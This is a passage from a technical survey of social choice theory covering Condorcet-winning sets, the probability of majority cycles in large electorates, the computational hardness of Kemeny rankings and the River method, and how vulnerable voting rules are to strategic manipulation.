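Researchers have made more progress when preferences depend on distance. In *Condorcet-Winning Sets and Peer Selection in Planar Metric Elections*, de Azevedo and Hennebelle (2026) prove that four members are enough for a Condorcet-winning set if people and alternatives are points in a plane and everyone prefers the nearer alternative. Three are enough if the voters choose from among themselves and measure distance by adding up their disagreements on the two issues, or by counting only the larger disagreement.

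For the three corner groups from the section on positions in a space, a set of two positions is enough, because choosing two of the corners gives two thirds of the population exactly what they want.

### When a set is a usable answer

The definition compares an option outside the set with each person's favourite option in it, so it best suits cases where people choose from the set for themselves. A library with room for five newspapers, for example, can choose them so that no majority of readers would prefer the same missing paper to all five. Up to 46.5 percent of readers might still prefer a particular missing paper.

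A shortlist is useful if the next stage brings new information, such as interviews or a public debate. Otherwise it only postpones the problem. With the three blocs, any two alternatives form a winning set, and each alternative would beat one of the others in a final vote, so whoever chooses the shortlist also determines the winner.

A council needs more than this definition provides. If 51 percent of people share a favourite, that favourite is a winning set by itself, and the other 49 percent may get nobody they like. Zilberstein and colleagues show that a set can be stable against outsiders without representing groups in proportion to their size, and can represent them proportionally without being stable. Song, Nguyen and Lin add that comparing an outsider only with a voter's favourite member is a weak test for a council of twenty, because the voter may dislike most of the council. They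 propose comparing the outsider with the voter's second favourite member, or third, and so on. Nineteen members are always enough to ensure that no majority prefers an outsider to their second favourite member, and some populations need at least five.

A stricter test than the definition of a Condorcet winning set requires every position outside the set to lose a majority vote to at least one member. No fixed number of members is always enough to pass this test. Song and colleagues report that a fixed number is enough if the required support is lowered from a majority to 49 percent, but the smallest size proven to be enough is 3,927 members.

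None of these sets can serve as a single law that binds everyone. A country cannot let each driver choose a side of the road, or go to war only for the citizens who favour it. A council can make such decisions, but its members must combine their own conflicting preferences, which can also produce a majority cycle.

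## Calculations of how often large electorates produce cycles

Lotteries and winning sets are most useful when no single alternative beats all the others. To estimate how often that happens, theorists assume that people's rankings come from some random process and calculate the chance of a cycle. Their estimates range from almost never to almost always, depending on the process.

### Random rankings

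The most common assumption is impartial culture, under which each voter picks a ranking independently and every ranking is equally likely. With three alternatives, the chance that a large electorate has no Condorcet winner is then 8.77 percent. Guilbaud worked this out in 1952. One way to get the figure is to start with A's chance of beating both B and C:

1. A voter ranks A first or last with probability 2/3, and so supports A against both rivals or opposes it against both. With probability 1/3, the voter ranks A second and supports it against only one. The correlation between A's two contests is therefore 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.
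2. In a large electorate, A's two margins follow a two-dimensional bell curve. With a correlation of 1/3, both are positive with probability 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/2π, or about 30.4 percent.
3. B and C have the same chance, and only one alternative can beat both others. The chance of a Condorcet winner is therefore three times as large, or 91.23 percent.

*The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (Hazła, Mossel and colleagues, 2018) gives the probability that a large electorate produces no cycle, when each voter ranks three candidates at random, as (3/2π) arccos(−1/3), or about 91.2 percent. The chance of a cycle is therefore about 8.8 percent. If all eight patterns of majority verdicts were equally likely, it would be 25 percent, because two of the eight are cycles. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (Harrison-Trainor, 2020) explains that the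 chance is lower because every ballot is a ranking, which makes the majority verdicts more likely to form a ranking too.

For m alternatives, Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025), in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, give a formula from a 1971 paper by Robert May (not the May who characterised majority voting). The chance of a Condorcet winner tends to

m/√π × ∫ e^(−u²) (1 − Φ(u))^(m−1) du,

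where the integral runs over all real numbers and Φ(u) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below u. To see where this comes from, imagine that each voter gives every alternative a random score and ranks them by score. Once we know A's scores, its contests against the other m − 1 alternatives are independent of one another. In a large electorate, A wins each of them with probability 1 − Φ(u), where u depends only on how good A's scores are. Averaging over u gives A's chance of beating every rival, and multiplying by m covers all the alternatives.

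Values that Harrison-Trainor and Hazła and colleagues list imply these chances of having no winner:

| Alternatives | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Condorcet winner | 8.77% | 17.55% | 25.13% | 31.52% | 41.51% | 48.87% | 74.5% |

With 1,000 alternatives, the chance that there is no Condorcet winner is about 99 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as the number of alternatives grows. The chance of at least one cycle is higher still, because the alternatives that a Condorcet winner beats can form a cycle among themselves.

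Adding voters makes a winner less likely under impartial culture, but only slightly. *Kelly's conjectures on Condorcet winner probabilities for odd electorates* (Kim and Shin, 2026) proves that, when the number of voters is odd, adding two voters always lowers the chance of a winner if there are at least three alternatives, and adding an alternative always lowers it if there are at least three voters. For three alternatives, the chance of no winner rises from 5.6 percent with three voters to 8.0 percent with 11, and then slowly toward 8.77 percent. With an even number of voters, ties can also prevent a winner. Caizergues and colleagues' formula implies that ties add about 12 percentage points to the chance of no winner with 100 voters, but only 0.12 points with a million.

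Pittel (2025), in *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner*, proves that the chance of such a winner tends to zero as the numbers of voters and alternatives both grow, even if the number of voters far exceeds the fourth power of the number of alternatives.

### Every division equally likely

Another model, impartial anonymous culture, makes every division of the voters among the rankings equally likely. Three voters can divide among six rankings in 56 ways, and two of those produce a cycle, so the chance is 3.6 percent instead of 5.6. In a large electorate, the chance is 1/16, or 6.25 percent.

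*Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles* (List 2001) credits Nicholas Miller with a test for cycles that helps to explain this number. The test pairs each ranking with its reverse. Let x be the number of people who rank ABC minus the number who rank CBA. Let y be BCA minus ACB, and z be CAB minus BAC. Then A beats B by x − y + z votes, B beats C by x + y − z, and C beats A by y + z − x. There is a cycle exactly when x, y and z all have the same sign and each is smaller in size than the other two combined. In Condorcet's electorate 2 they are 15, 17 and 8, so there is a cycle. In electorate 1 they are −16, −4 and 2, so there is no cycle because the signs differ.

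Under impartial anonymous culture, the three signs agree a quarter of the time. The three sizes behave like the pieces of a stick broken at two random points, and in a quarter of cases the largest is no bigger than the other two combined. Multiplying the two quarters gives a 1/16 probability of a cycle. Under impartial culture, the signs also agree a quarter of the time, but the sizes tend to be more alike. The largest is no bigger than the other two combined in about 35 percent of cases, which again gives a probability of 8.77 percent.

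Both models leave out anything that might make people's preferences similar. No alternative is better or better known than another, the alternatives do not fall along a political spectrum, and voters do not persuade each other. Impartial culture is especially artificial for large electorates because it implies a near tie on every question. With a million voters, the share holding each of the six rankings is almost always within about a tenth of a percentage point of one sixth, and a typical head-to-head margin is about 1,000 votes.

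### How bad the worst case is

*The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles* (Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman, 2003) showed that, for three alternatives, moving away from impartial culture usually makes cycles less likely. The result covers random samples from any population whose own majority preferences are transitive, counting ties, even if some members rank alternatives as equal.

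If the population prefers A to B, a large sample will almost certainly do so too, so a cycle would require the sample to prefer B to C and C to A. The population must clearly prefer the opposite in at least one of those two pairs, because otherwise transitivity would put B at least level with A. The chance of a cycle therefore tends to zero as the sample grows. Cycles can remain likely only if all three pairs are tied in the population. Tsetlin and colleagues proved that impartial culture has the highest chance of cycles among populations with three such ties, and they conjecture that it is also the worst case for more than three options.

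In simulations by Jones and others with three candidates and 1,000,001 voters, cycles occurred 5.6 percent of the time when voters could rank candidates as equal, compared with 8.8 percent when rankings were strict. The drop is weak evidence that indifference prevents cycles in practice, because almost any change to impartial culture makes them less frequent.

The theorem concerns the limit of very large samples. For any fixed sample size, some populations with transitive majority preferences produce cycles much more often. Suppose 50.002 percent of people rank ABC, 24.999 percent rank BCA and 24.999 percent rank CAB. A beats B and B beats C by about 50 percentage points each, but A beats C by only 0.004 percentage points. In a random sample of a million, C beats A almost half the time, which creates a cycle. In a much larger sample, A would nearly always beat C.

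Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, found the lowest possible chance of a winner for any odd number of voters who choose their rankings independently from the same distribution. This minimum occurs in a cyclic population, where each voter is equally likely to choose any rotation of a single ranking, such as ABC, BCA or CAB. With three voters, there is no winner 22 percent of the time. With 101 voters, there is no winner over 99.9 percent of the time, because a winner exists only if one of the three rankings gets more than half the votes. This disproves William Gehrlein's earlier claim that impartial culture is the worst case in general.

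### What a larger electorate changes

The effect of size is easiest to see for a single pair. Suppose a population prefers A to B by a margin of d, meaning that a share p = (1 + d)/2 prefers A and a share q = (1 − d)/2 prefers B. If we draw n people at random, the chance that B ties or wins is at most exp(−nd²/2), for the following reasons:

1. Give each person in the sample the number √(q/p) if they prefer A and √(p/q) if they prefer B, and multiply all n numbers together. If B ties or wins, the product is at least 1.
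2. Each person's number is 2√(pq) on average, which equals √(1 − d²). The product is therefore (1 − d²)^(n/2) on average, which is at most exp(−nd²/2).
3. The product is always positive, so its chance of reaching 1 cannot exceed its average.

For a margin of 1 percent, such as 50.5 to 49.5, the bounds are:

| People in the sample | Greatest possible chance of reversing or tying the pair |
|---|---|
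| 10,000 | 61% |
| 100,000 | 0.7% |
| 1,000,000 | exp(−50), or about 2 in 10²² |

With 20 alternatives there are 190 pairs. If the population has a transitive majority ranking and every margin is at least 1 percent, the chance that a sample of a million gets any of the pairs wrong is below 4 in 10²⁰. *On the probabilities of correct or incorrect majority preference relations* derives both upper and lower bounds on the chance that a random sample reproduces a population's majority preferences. (Bounds like these also make it possible to question a sample instead of everybody.)

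Even a small shared tendency is therefore enough to prevent cycles in a large electorate. Suppose 99 percent of people choose their rankings at random and the other 1 percent all choose ABC. The expected margins of A over B, B over C and A over C are then 1 percent each. With a million voters, the chance of a cycle falls from 8.77 percent to almost zero. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026) discusses a model of this kind, called perturbed culture, in which the chance of having no Condorcet winner tends to zero as the electorate grows, however slight the lean towards one ranking.

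In the Mallows model, a ranking becomes less likely with each swap of neighbouring alternatives that separates it from a reference ranking. Caizergues and colleagues give a formula for the chance that the top alternative in the reference ranking is not the Condorcet winner, and this chance falls quickly as the number of voters grows. If there are three alternatives and each swap halves the probability, about 38 percent of people hold the reference ranking. The chance is then about 1 in 2,300 with 100 voters and about 1 in 10²⁷ with 1,000 voters.

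A larger electorate reflects the underlying preferences more reliably, whether or not they are cyclic. In the population with three equal blocs, each majority has a margin of one third. A random sample of only 1,000 people would reverse or tie the result for a given pair with probability at most exp(−55), so it is almost certain to contain the same cycle. List concludes that slight but systematic departures from impartial culture can send the chance of a cycle either to zero or to one as the electorate grows. List argues that zero is more typical, because a cycle requires several conditions to hold together, and breaking any one of them prevents it. That is a reasonable guess about populations in general, but it doesn't establish whether a particular country's preferences are cyclic.

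*The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) allows voters' preferences to come from different distributions, with an adversary choosing each voter's distribution from a permitted list. If no mixture of the permitted distributions has a majority cycle, including cycles that contain ties, the chance of a cycle falls exponentially toward zero as the number of voters grows, whatever the adversary chooses. If some mixture does have such a cycle, the adversary can keep the chance from approaching zero.

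### Voters and candidates in a space

Spatial models give preferences a shared structure that impartial culture lacks. Suppose voters' ideal points follow a bell-shaped distribution around a centre, and everyone prefers the nearer of two candidates. The voters who prefer A to B lie on A's side of the line halfway between them. If A is nearer the centre, that side contains the centre and therefore more than half of the population. The majority ranking therefore orders candidates by their distance from the centre, so it cannot be cyclic.

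A small difference in the candidates' distances from the centre is enough to decide the result. If voters' positions have a standard deviation of 1, and A is 0.5 units to the right of the centre and B is 0.6 units to the left, A gets about 52 percent of the vote. The chance that a random sample of a million voters reverses this result is around exp(−800) at most. With three separate clusters of voters, there may be no such centre, and well-placed candidates can produce a cycle that also persists in a large sample.

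The bound on reversals suggests why Niemi's simulations, which *Partial Single-Peakedness* describes, produced fewer cycles when more voters' preferences fitted a single line. Suppose only 2 percent of a million voters have single-peaked preferences with B in the middle, split evenly among ABC, BAC, BCA and CBA, while everyone else picks a ranking at random. Three quarters of the 2 percent prefer B to A, and three quarters prefer B to C, so B has an expected margin of 1 percent of the electorate in both contests. That makes B almost certain to be the Condorcet winner.

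### Close contests and voters who influence each other

These reassuring results depend on margins that are large compared with random variation. Hazła and colleagues studied impartial culture when every head-to-head contest is nearly tied, with margins much smaller than the square root of the number of voters (far fewer than 1,000 votes for a million voters). Every pattern of majority outcomes then becomes about equally likely. With three alternatives, a cycle occurs 25 percent of the time. With m alternatives, the chance of a Condorcet winner is m/2^(m−1), or about 2 percent for ten. The same holds if all but one of the contests are this close. An ordinary close election is different because usually only the contest between the two leading candidates is nearly tied.

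Voters also influence each other, which impartial culture rules out. *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem* (Koehler and Mossel, 2020) analyses a model from physics in which a profile becomes less likely the more its voters disagree. The strength of this effect is β, and β = 0 is impartial culture. With three alternatives and β below 3/4, the chance of a Condorcet winner in a large electorate is (3/2π) arccos(3/(4β − 9)). Cycles therefore become rarer as influence grows, falling to 5.4 percent at β = 3/8 and approaching zero at β = 3/4. Beyond that threshold, influence is strong enough to draw the whole electorate towards one ranking, though the model favours none in advance, and the probability of a cycle shrinks exponentially with the number of voters.

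Influence between voters has to spread widely to eliminate cycles in large electorates. In another version of the model, each voter is influenced by only one partner, and the chance of a cycle does not fall to zero as the electorate grows, however strong the tie. Even if partners always agree, a million voters behave like 500,000 independent ones, which is still a large impartial culture.

### How often any independent rule must fail

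All these figures are for majority voting. Arrow's theorem applies to every non-dictatorial rule that meets the independence and Pareto conditions, but it guarantees only that each rule fails to give a ranking on at least one profile. With three alternatives and a million voters, a rule could fail on just one profile in 6 to the power of a million, which would hardly matter. Quantitative versions of the theorem show that failures cannot be that rare under impartial culture.

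Kalai (2002) took the first step in *A Fourier-theoretic perspective on the Condorcet paradox and Arrow's theorem*. The result covers three alternatives and balanced rules, under which each alternative in a pair wins on exactly half of all profiles. If such a rule meets the independence condition and produces cycles on less than a share ε of profiles, then it matches a dictatorship (or the reverse of one person's ranking) on all but a share Kε, where K is the same for any number of voters.

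Mossel (2009), in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem*, extended this to unbalanced rules and longer lists. For three alternatives, the rule must meet these conditions:

- it satisfies independence;
- for every pair, each alternative has at least a chance ε of ranking above the other;
- it differs from every dictatorship on at least a share ε of profiles.

The rule then fails on at least a fraction δ of profiles, where δ depends on ε but not on the number of voters. The second condition excludes rules that almost always put the same alternative first or last. Such rules can avoid cycles by largely ignoring the ballots.

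The proof depends on how often each voter is pivotal, meaning that a change in that voter's preference would change the result for a pair. Mossel shows that if one voter is often pivotal for A against B, and another for B against C, both must be pivotal at the same time on a fixed share of profiles. At least one of the 36 combinations of rankings these two voters might hold then produces a cycle, so the rule produces a cycle on at least 1/36 of that share. If no voter is often pivotal, the results for the three pairs approximately follow a bell curve, as they do for majority voting, and cycles again have a fixed probability. The remaining rules have a single influential voter, and they either produce cycles or are close to dictatorships.

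Mossel's guaranteed share is extremely small, at exp(−C/ε²¹) for some constant C. For ε = 1 percent, the exponent is −C × 10⁴². Keller (2010), in *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, raised the share to a constant times ε³ and showed that this is close to the best possible. Keller's constant is still extremely small, so the theorem does not give a useful percentage. Mossel also cites a more informative related result, that among balanced rules in which no single voter has much influence, majority voting has the lowest chance of failure in large electorates. Under impartial culture with three alternatives, no such rule can bring that chance appreciably below 8.77 percent.

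These theorems, like Arrow's, do not apply to the Borda and Kemeny rules, which violate his independence condition. The theorems are also compatible with majority voting rarely failing in populations with a shared tendency. Koehler and Mossel report that a quantitative version holds for any distribution from which voters choose independently, as long as every ranking has a nonzero probability. This is consistent with the bound of exp(−50) for a population with 1 percent margins, because majority voting in such a population almost always gives the same ranking. It is therefore close to a rule with a fixed result, which the theorem exempts.

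## The cost of collecting and computing a collective ranking

Even when a good collective ranking exists, someone has to collect people's preferences and compute the ranking from them. This work grows greatly with the number of alternatives but only slightly with the number of people.

### Counting and sampling voters

A computer can count the head-to-head votes among 20 alternatives by reading each ballot once and updating 190 running totals, one for each pair. Three million ballots require 570 million updates, which take seconds. Twice as many ballots take twice as long. Districts can also count separately and add up their totals.

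The group does not need a ballot from everyone. Suppose n people drawn at random rank the alternatives. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the share of the sample that prefers A to B differs from the population's share by more than ε with probability at most 2exp(−2nε²). The chance that any of the 190 pairs is off by more than ε is at most 190 times that. For an error of one percentage point and a 5 percent chance of failure, this gives

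n = ln(2 × 190/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 44,700.

About 45,000 random respondents are therefore enough to estimate all 190 shares to within one percentage point with 95 percent confidence. Population size does not appear in the formula, so the same sample size works for a city or for eight billion people. If errors of three points are acceptable, 5,000 respondents are enough.

The Kemeny rule picks the ranking that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with people's own rankings, so it needs only the share of people who prefer one option to the other in each pair. Twenty options make 190 pairs. If a sample estimates every share to within one percentage point, its Kemeny ranking disagrees with the average person on at most 3.8 more pairs than the best possible ranking does. However, a sample with that margin of error cannot settle a pair that splits 50.2 to 49.8, and the guarantee fails if the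 people who decline to answer have different preferences from those who answer.

The respondents have more work than the computer. Someone who sorts 20 alternatives by comparing two at a time may need at least 62 comparisons, because 61 yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 2.3 × 10¹⁸ of the 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rankings. If each person compared only one pair, the same accuracy would require about 8.5 million people. Developers who train AI systems on human preferences normally work with such sparse answers.

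### Finding the Kemeny ranking

A computer that checked a billion rankings per second would need 77 years to try every ranking of 20 alternatives. A much quicker method relies on the fact that any number of alternatives taken from the top of the best ranking must be in the best order among themselves. A program can therefore find the best order for every set of two alternatives, use those to find the best order for every set of three, and so on. This is easy for 20 alternatives, which have only 1,048,576 subsets. But each additional alternative doubles the number of subsets, and 100 alternatives have about 10³⁰.

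There is good reason to think that no method can find a Kemeny ranking fast in every case, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved in 1989 that finding one is NP-hard, so a fast method would also give fast solutions to every problem whose solutions are quick to check, including many in scheduling and logistics that have resisted decades of effort. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

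Computing a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard for any fixed number of voters that is three or more, so the difficulty does not come from the number of voters. *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) settled a question that had been open for 25 years, with a proof that the AI model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found. With one or two voters the problem is easy, because any voter's own ranking is a Kemeny ranking.

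The proof draws each majority verdict as an arrow from winner to loser. A Kemeny ranking corresponds to reversing arrows until no cycles remain, while keeping the total majority margin of the reversed arrows as small as possible. Peters arranges blocks of alternatives in groups of six, A to F. Exactly two orders of the blocks, ABCDEF and DAEBFC, minimise this total within a group, so each group works like a switch with two positions. Further alternatives link pairs of switches and add less to the total when the two switches are in opposite positions. Finding the best ranking therefore also solves the problem of dividing the points of a network into two sets with as many links as possible between them, which is known to be NP-hard.

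Even checking a proposed ranking is difficult. *Kemeny Consensus Complexity* (2021) proves that deciding whether a given ranking is a Kemeny ranking is coNP-complete. Critics can therefore refute an announced result by producing a better ranking, but officials may have no short proof that theirs is the best.

NP-hardness describes the worst cases, but many profiles are much easier. If majority voting produces no cycles, sorting the alternatives by their number of head-to-head wins gives the Kemeny ranking. *Faster Algorithms for Feedback Arc Set Tournament, Kemeny Rank Aggregation* (Karpinski and Schudy, 2010) shows that any alternative that belongs to no three-way cycle can be set aside and put back afterwards. Its exact algorithm starts from a rough ranking, works out how far each alternative could be from its proper place, and searches only within those limits. If the average voter disagrees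 with the best ranking on d pairs, the main part of the running time grows exponentially with √d instead of d, so the algorithm runs much faster when voters mostly agree. *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets* (2026) describes considerable progress on exact methods that allow ties, but these methods still need a lot of computing for a few hundred alternatives, especially when voters disagree.

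Approximations are quick, but their guarantees vary in usefulness. According to *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (2026), minimising the total difference in positions, instead of the number of reversed pairs, produces a ranking with at most twice the minimum number of disagreements. The Borda ranking has at most five times the minimum. These limits mean little in a divided population. If the best ranking of 20 alternatives disagrees with the average voter on 60 pairs, the first limit is 120, which is more than the 95 a random ranking would average. Karpinski and Schudy cite a scheme with a stronger guarantee. It comes within any chosen percentage of the minimum in polynomial time, although greater precision takes longer.

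### The River method

A group that needs only a winner can avoid the problem. The River method, a refinement of Split Cycle, goes through pairs of alternatives from the largest majority margin to the smallest. It draws an arrow from the winner of each pair to the loser, unless the loser already has an arrow pointing to it or the new arrow would complete a cycle. The one alternative with no arrow pointing to it wins.

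In the nine-person example, River accepts A's win over B and B's win over C, then rejects C's narrow win over A because it would complete a cycle, so A wins. If C's supporters object that a majority prefers C to A, the reply is that A beats B and B beats C, both by more than C's margin over A. River always provides such a chain, which makes its result much easier to defend than a Kemeny ranking.

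When margins are equal, the order in which River takes them can change the winner. With the three blocs of a million, each alternative wins under some order. A neutral solution is to declare every alternative that wins under some order a winner. Under Ranked Pairs, a similar method without the limit of one arrow per loser, deciding whether a given alternative wins in this sense is NP-complete. *Cost-Free Neutrality for the River Method* (Döring, Malanowski and Neubert, 2026) shows how to find all of River's winners in polynomial time. River's answer is less complete, however, because its arrows form a tree below the winner and need not rank all the other alternatives.

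### Choosing whole packages

The number of alternatives grows fastest when a group decides several issues together. Twenty yes-or-no issues make 1,048,576 possible packages, which nobody could rank. Voting on each issue separately requires only 20 answers from each person, but it can produce a package that a majority dislikes. Suppose two of five people want all three of a town's proposed projects, and the other three each want just one, each a different project. Every project wins 3–2, but the three people who want only one project would rather have none than all of them.

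Approving all three projects does, however, maximise total agreement. It matches 9 of people's 15 wishes, while rejecting everything matches 6. *Single-Winner Voting on Matchings* (Boehmer and Dierking, 2026) finds a similar contrast in a harder setting where a company's managers disagree about which intern should get which post. With 20 interns and 20 posts, there are as many ways to fill all the posts as there are rankings of 20 alternatives. If each manager's satisfaction is proportional to the number of their preferred placements that the company adopts, an assignment with the highest total satisfaction is easy to compute. But deciding whether any assignment is a Condorcet winner is NP-hard.

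Small changes in what people will accept can also make the problem much harder. If every manager will tolerate losing one preferred placement, the assignment must include at least one of any two placements that a manager wants. Computers can quickly solve systems of conditions on two items each, so it is easy to find out whether some assignment satisfies every manager. If managers will tolerate losing two, the assignment must include at least one of any three, and the problem becomes NP-hard because conditions on three items lead to 3-SAT, the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

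### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of "true" or "false" for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, from 1999, was that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new exponent as roughly n log log n/√(log n), which is a shrinking fraction of n as n grows. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later, with a proof that an internal Claude model discovered.

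The refutation removes the support for results that assumed the hypothesis. Karpinski and Schudy had used the hypothesis to show that the √d in their exponent was essentially the best possible for a closely related problem where the arrows can have any weights. Their argument no longer rules out a faster method.

But most of the loss may be recoverable. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to the weaker Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which is consistent with the new algorithms. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm can reduce the exponent to n^(1−ε) for any fixed ε above zero. Applied to Karpinski and Schudy's argument, the paper's general theorem still rules out an exponent of d^(1/2−ε), which is only slightly weaker than the earlier result.

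Finding a Kemeny ranking is still NP-hard after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because NP-hardness does not depend on that hypothesis. The new running time still grows faster than any fixed power of n, so P ≠ NP remains plausible. The discovery also does not help anyone count votes today. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. For methods of the type Anthropic used, *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) finds no gain on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

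### When honesty does not pay

All these calculations assume that people report their real preferences. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975, covers rules that pick one winner for every possible set of rankings. If at least three alternatives can win under such a rule, a voter can sometimes get a winner they prefer by reporting a false ranking. The only exceptions are rules under which one particular voter always gets their favourite among the possible winners.

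The theorem can be proved from Arrow's. Given a rule that never rewards lying, we can rank any two options x and y by moving both to the top of every ballot, keeping each voter's order between them, and seeing which one wins. The resulting collective ranking meets the Pareto and independence conditions, so by Arrow's theorem it has a dictator, and so does the original rule.

Here is how lying can pay under the Borda rule in a population of a million:

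| Ranking | People | If A's and B's supporters all lie |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 490,000 | ACB |
| BAC | 480,000 | BCA |
| CAB | 15,000 | CAB |
| CBA | 15,000 | CBA |
| Points for A | 1,475,000 | 995,000 |
| Points for B | 1,465,000 | 975,000 |
| Points for C | 60,000 | 1,030,000 |

A wins if everyone is honest. Each of B's supporters can take a point from A by submitting BCA, so 10,000 of them can produce a tie and one more can make B win. If all of B's supporters do this and all of A's supporters do the same to B, C wins, even though 97 percent of the population rank it last.

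The median avoids this problem when preferences are single-peaked. Among the three people who favour tax rates of 20, 30 and 70 percent, the one who wants 70 gains nothing by reporting 100, because the median is still 30. Reporting 10 would lower the median to 20, which is further from what they want. In general, a voter on one side of the median can move it only by reporting a rate on the other side, which moves it further from their favourite. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply because it covers rules that must work for every possible ranking, including that of someone who likes 20 and 70 percent but hates 30.

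### Single voters and coalitions

In a large electorate, one person rarely has reason to lie. If a million people choose between two options by tossing coins, the chance that one more vote decides the result is about 1 in 1,250. If the population leans one way by one percentage point, the chance is negligible (at most exp(−50), by the bound in the previous section).

*Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* cites a result by Lirong Xia that, for many common rules and random rankings, the probability that a coalition of B manipulators among n voters succeeds is on the order of B/√n until it levels off. In an electorate of a million, a coalition of around 1,000 people, or 0.1% of voters, has a substantial chance of success.

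The same paper uses a model called perturbed culture, in which a share θ of people hold one particular ranking and the rest choose theirs at random. Each rule has a threshold for θ. In large electorates, some coalition can almost always gain by lying if θ is below the threshold, and almost never if it is above.

The threshold for plurality voting is easy to derive. With five alternatives, the leading one, A, gets a share θ + (1 − θ)/5 of the first choices. Half of the random voters, a share (1 − θ)/2, prefer B to A. If they all vote for B, they win as long as θ is below 3/13, or about 23 percent. The thresholds for several rules are:

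| Rule | 5 alternatives | 10 alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff | 0% | 0% |
| Split Cycle | 14% | 14% |
| Kemeny | 20% | 23% |
| Plurality | 23% | 29% |
| Borda | 50% | 73% |

Instant-runoff voting resists manipulation by coalitions best, by a wide margin. In profiles based on Netflix users' ratings of between 3 and 11 films, coalitions could manipulate it less than 12 percent of the time. When rankings are completely random, the chance of successful manipulation approaches 100 percent for many rules as the electorate grows, but *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* (2026) proves that the limit for instant-runoff is below 100 percent.

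These figures overstate the practical danger of manipulation, because they count a profile as manipulable if a coalition of any size could succeed, assuming it knows every ballot and meets no resistance. The Borda example shows that the outcome can be very different when the other side responds.

### What manipulators need to know

Recent work examines how much people must know before lying about their preferences becomes worthwhile. *Worst-case Strategy-proofness* (2026) notes that real voters have only partial information, from sources such as opinion polls and prediction markets.

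Yoshimura (2026), in *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, studies rules that use only first choices. It assumes that voters lie only if lying might help them and cannot hurt them, whatever is on the ballots they have not seen. Yoshimura measures the smallest number of other people's ballots a voter must know for such a lie to be possible. For rules that treat voters alike, respect unanimity and never make a winner lose because someone switches to it, this number is at most half the electorate, rounded up. The median rule reaches that limit when the number of voters is odd, even if preferences are not single-peaked. With 1,000,001 voters, nobody could lie safely under this rule without knowing at least 500,001 other ballots.

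A rule can have few profiles that allow manipulation and still require little information to manipulate. One such rule keeps the status quo unless everyone names the same alternative. Yoshimura notes that, when there are more voters than alternatives, this rule has the fewest manipulable profiles of any rule of its type that treats people alike and lets every alternative win. Yet a voter can have enough information to manipulate it after seeing one other ballot. If a voter wants P but prefers Q to the status quo, and learns that somebody else has named Q, then P can no longer win, so naming Q can't hurt and might help.

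*Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) studies the case where coalitions need no information about outsiders. If a rule always elects an alternative that more than half the voters rank first, any majority that can agree on a compromise can secure it by ranking it first. But its members must trust each other, and that trust is hard to establish among half a million people with secret ballots.

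### Whether difficulty protects a rule

Working out how a coalition should fill in its ballots under the Borda rule is NP-hard, and some theorists have hoped that such difficulty would be another obstacle to strategic voting. But NP-hardness again describes the worst case as the number of alternatives grows. With five alternatives there are only 120 possible ballots, and B's supporters in the example could see without a computer that they should rank A last.

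A rule can also be open to manipulation even if its result is hard to compute. *Kemeny Consensus Complexity* shows that manipulators who want a particular Kemeny ranking can easily find their best strategy, though checking whether it has succeeded is hard. They all submit the ranking they want, since no other ballot improves its score as much relative to any rival. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* provides more direct evidence, from profiles with up to 11 alternatives and 299,107 voters. In almost every profile, its software determined whether a coalition could manipulate the result, for the Kemeny rule as well as for simpler ones. Among the NP-hard rules, Dodgson's left the most profiles undecided, about 5 percent.

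Computational difficulty offers little protection against manipulation when there are few alternatives. When there are hundreds, it may stop manipulators from predicting the result, but the officials counting the votes face the same difficulty.

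## Majority cycles in data from elections and surveys

To measure how often real electorates produce cycles, we need voters' rankings, but most ballots record only a first choice. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, therefore used surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021. The 424,413 respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. Barbaro and Kurella turned these ratings into rankings, treating equal ratings as indifference and placing unrated parties last.

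None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle at the top. Only one of the 41 presidential elections did, in Peru in 2011.

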